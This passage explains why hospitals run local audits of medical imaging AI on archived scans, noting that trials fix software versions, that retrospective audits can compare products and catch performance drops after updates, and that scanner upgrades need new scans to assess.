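A trial takes years, and manufacturers keep updating their products in the meantime. MASAI enrolled its last women in December 2022 and reported its interval cancer results in January 2026, so the software it tested was at least three years old by then. SAMURAI-fracture keeps RBfracture at version 2.4 throughout. This is the right choice for a trial, but a hospital that later installs another version will need its own evidence that that version performs as well.

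An audit can provide that evidence in weeks if the scans and outcomes are already on file. It uses the hospital's own patients and scanners, and nobody's care depends on an untested threshold. The Scottish study was retrospective. It showed that the preset threshold would recall nearly half of all women, and it did so before the threshold had caused any unnecessary recalls.

Past scans also allow comparisons that would be impractical in a trial. The Sheffield researchers could run seven products on one set of X-rays. A trial that gave each product its own group of patients, with the same number of visible cancers in each group, would need more than 36,000 people. A hospital can use this kind of comparison to reject unsuitable products before paying for a trial of those that remain.

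Hall quotes an editorial in which the radiologist Paola Clauser uses the evidence on automation bias to argue for local audits. Radiologists who are used to good software may not notice when an update makes it worse. Clauser therefore recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of images that represents its own patients.

Testing on archived scans can show the effect of a software update, but not of a scanner upgrade made after the scans were taken. If a department runs the old and new versions of the AI on the same scans, any difference in output must come from the new version. To measure the effect of the scanner upgrade, the department also needs a sample of scans taken after it.
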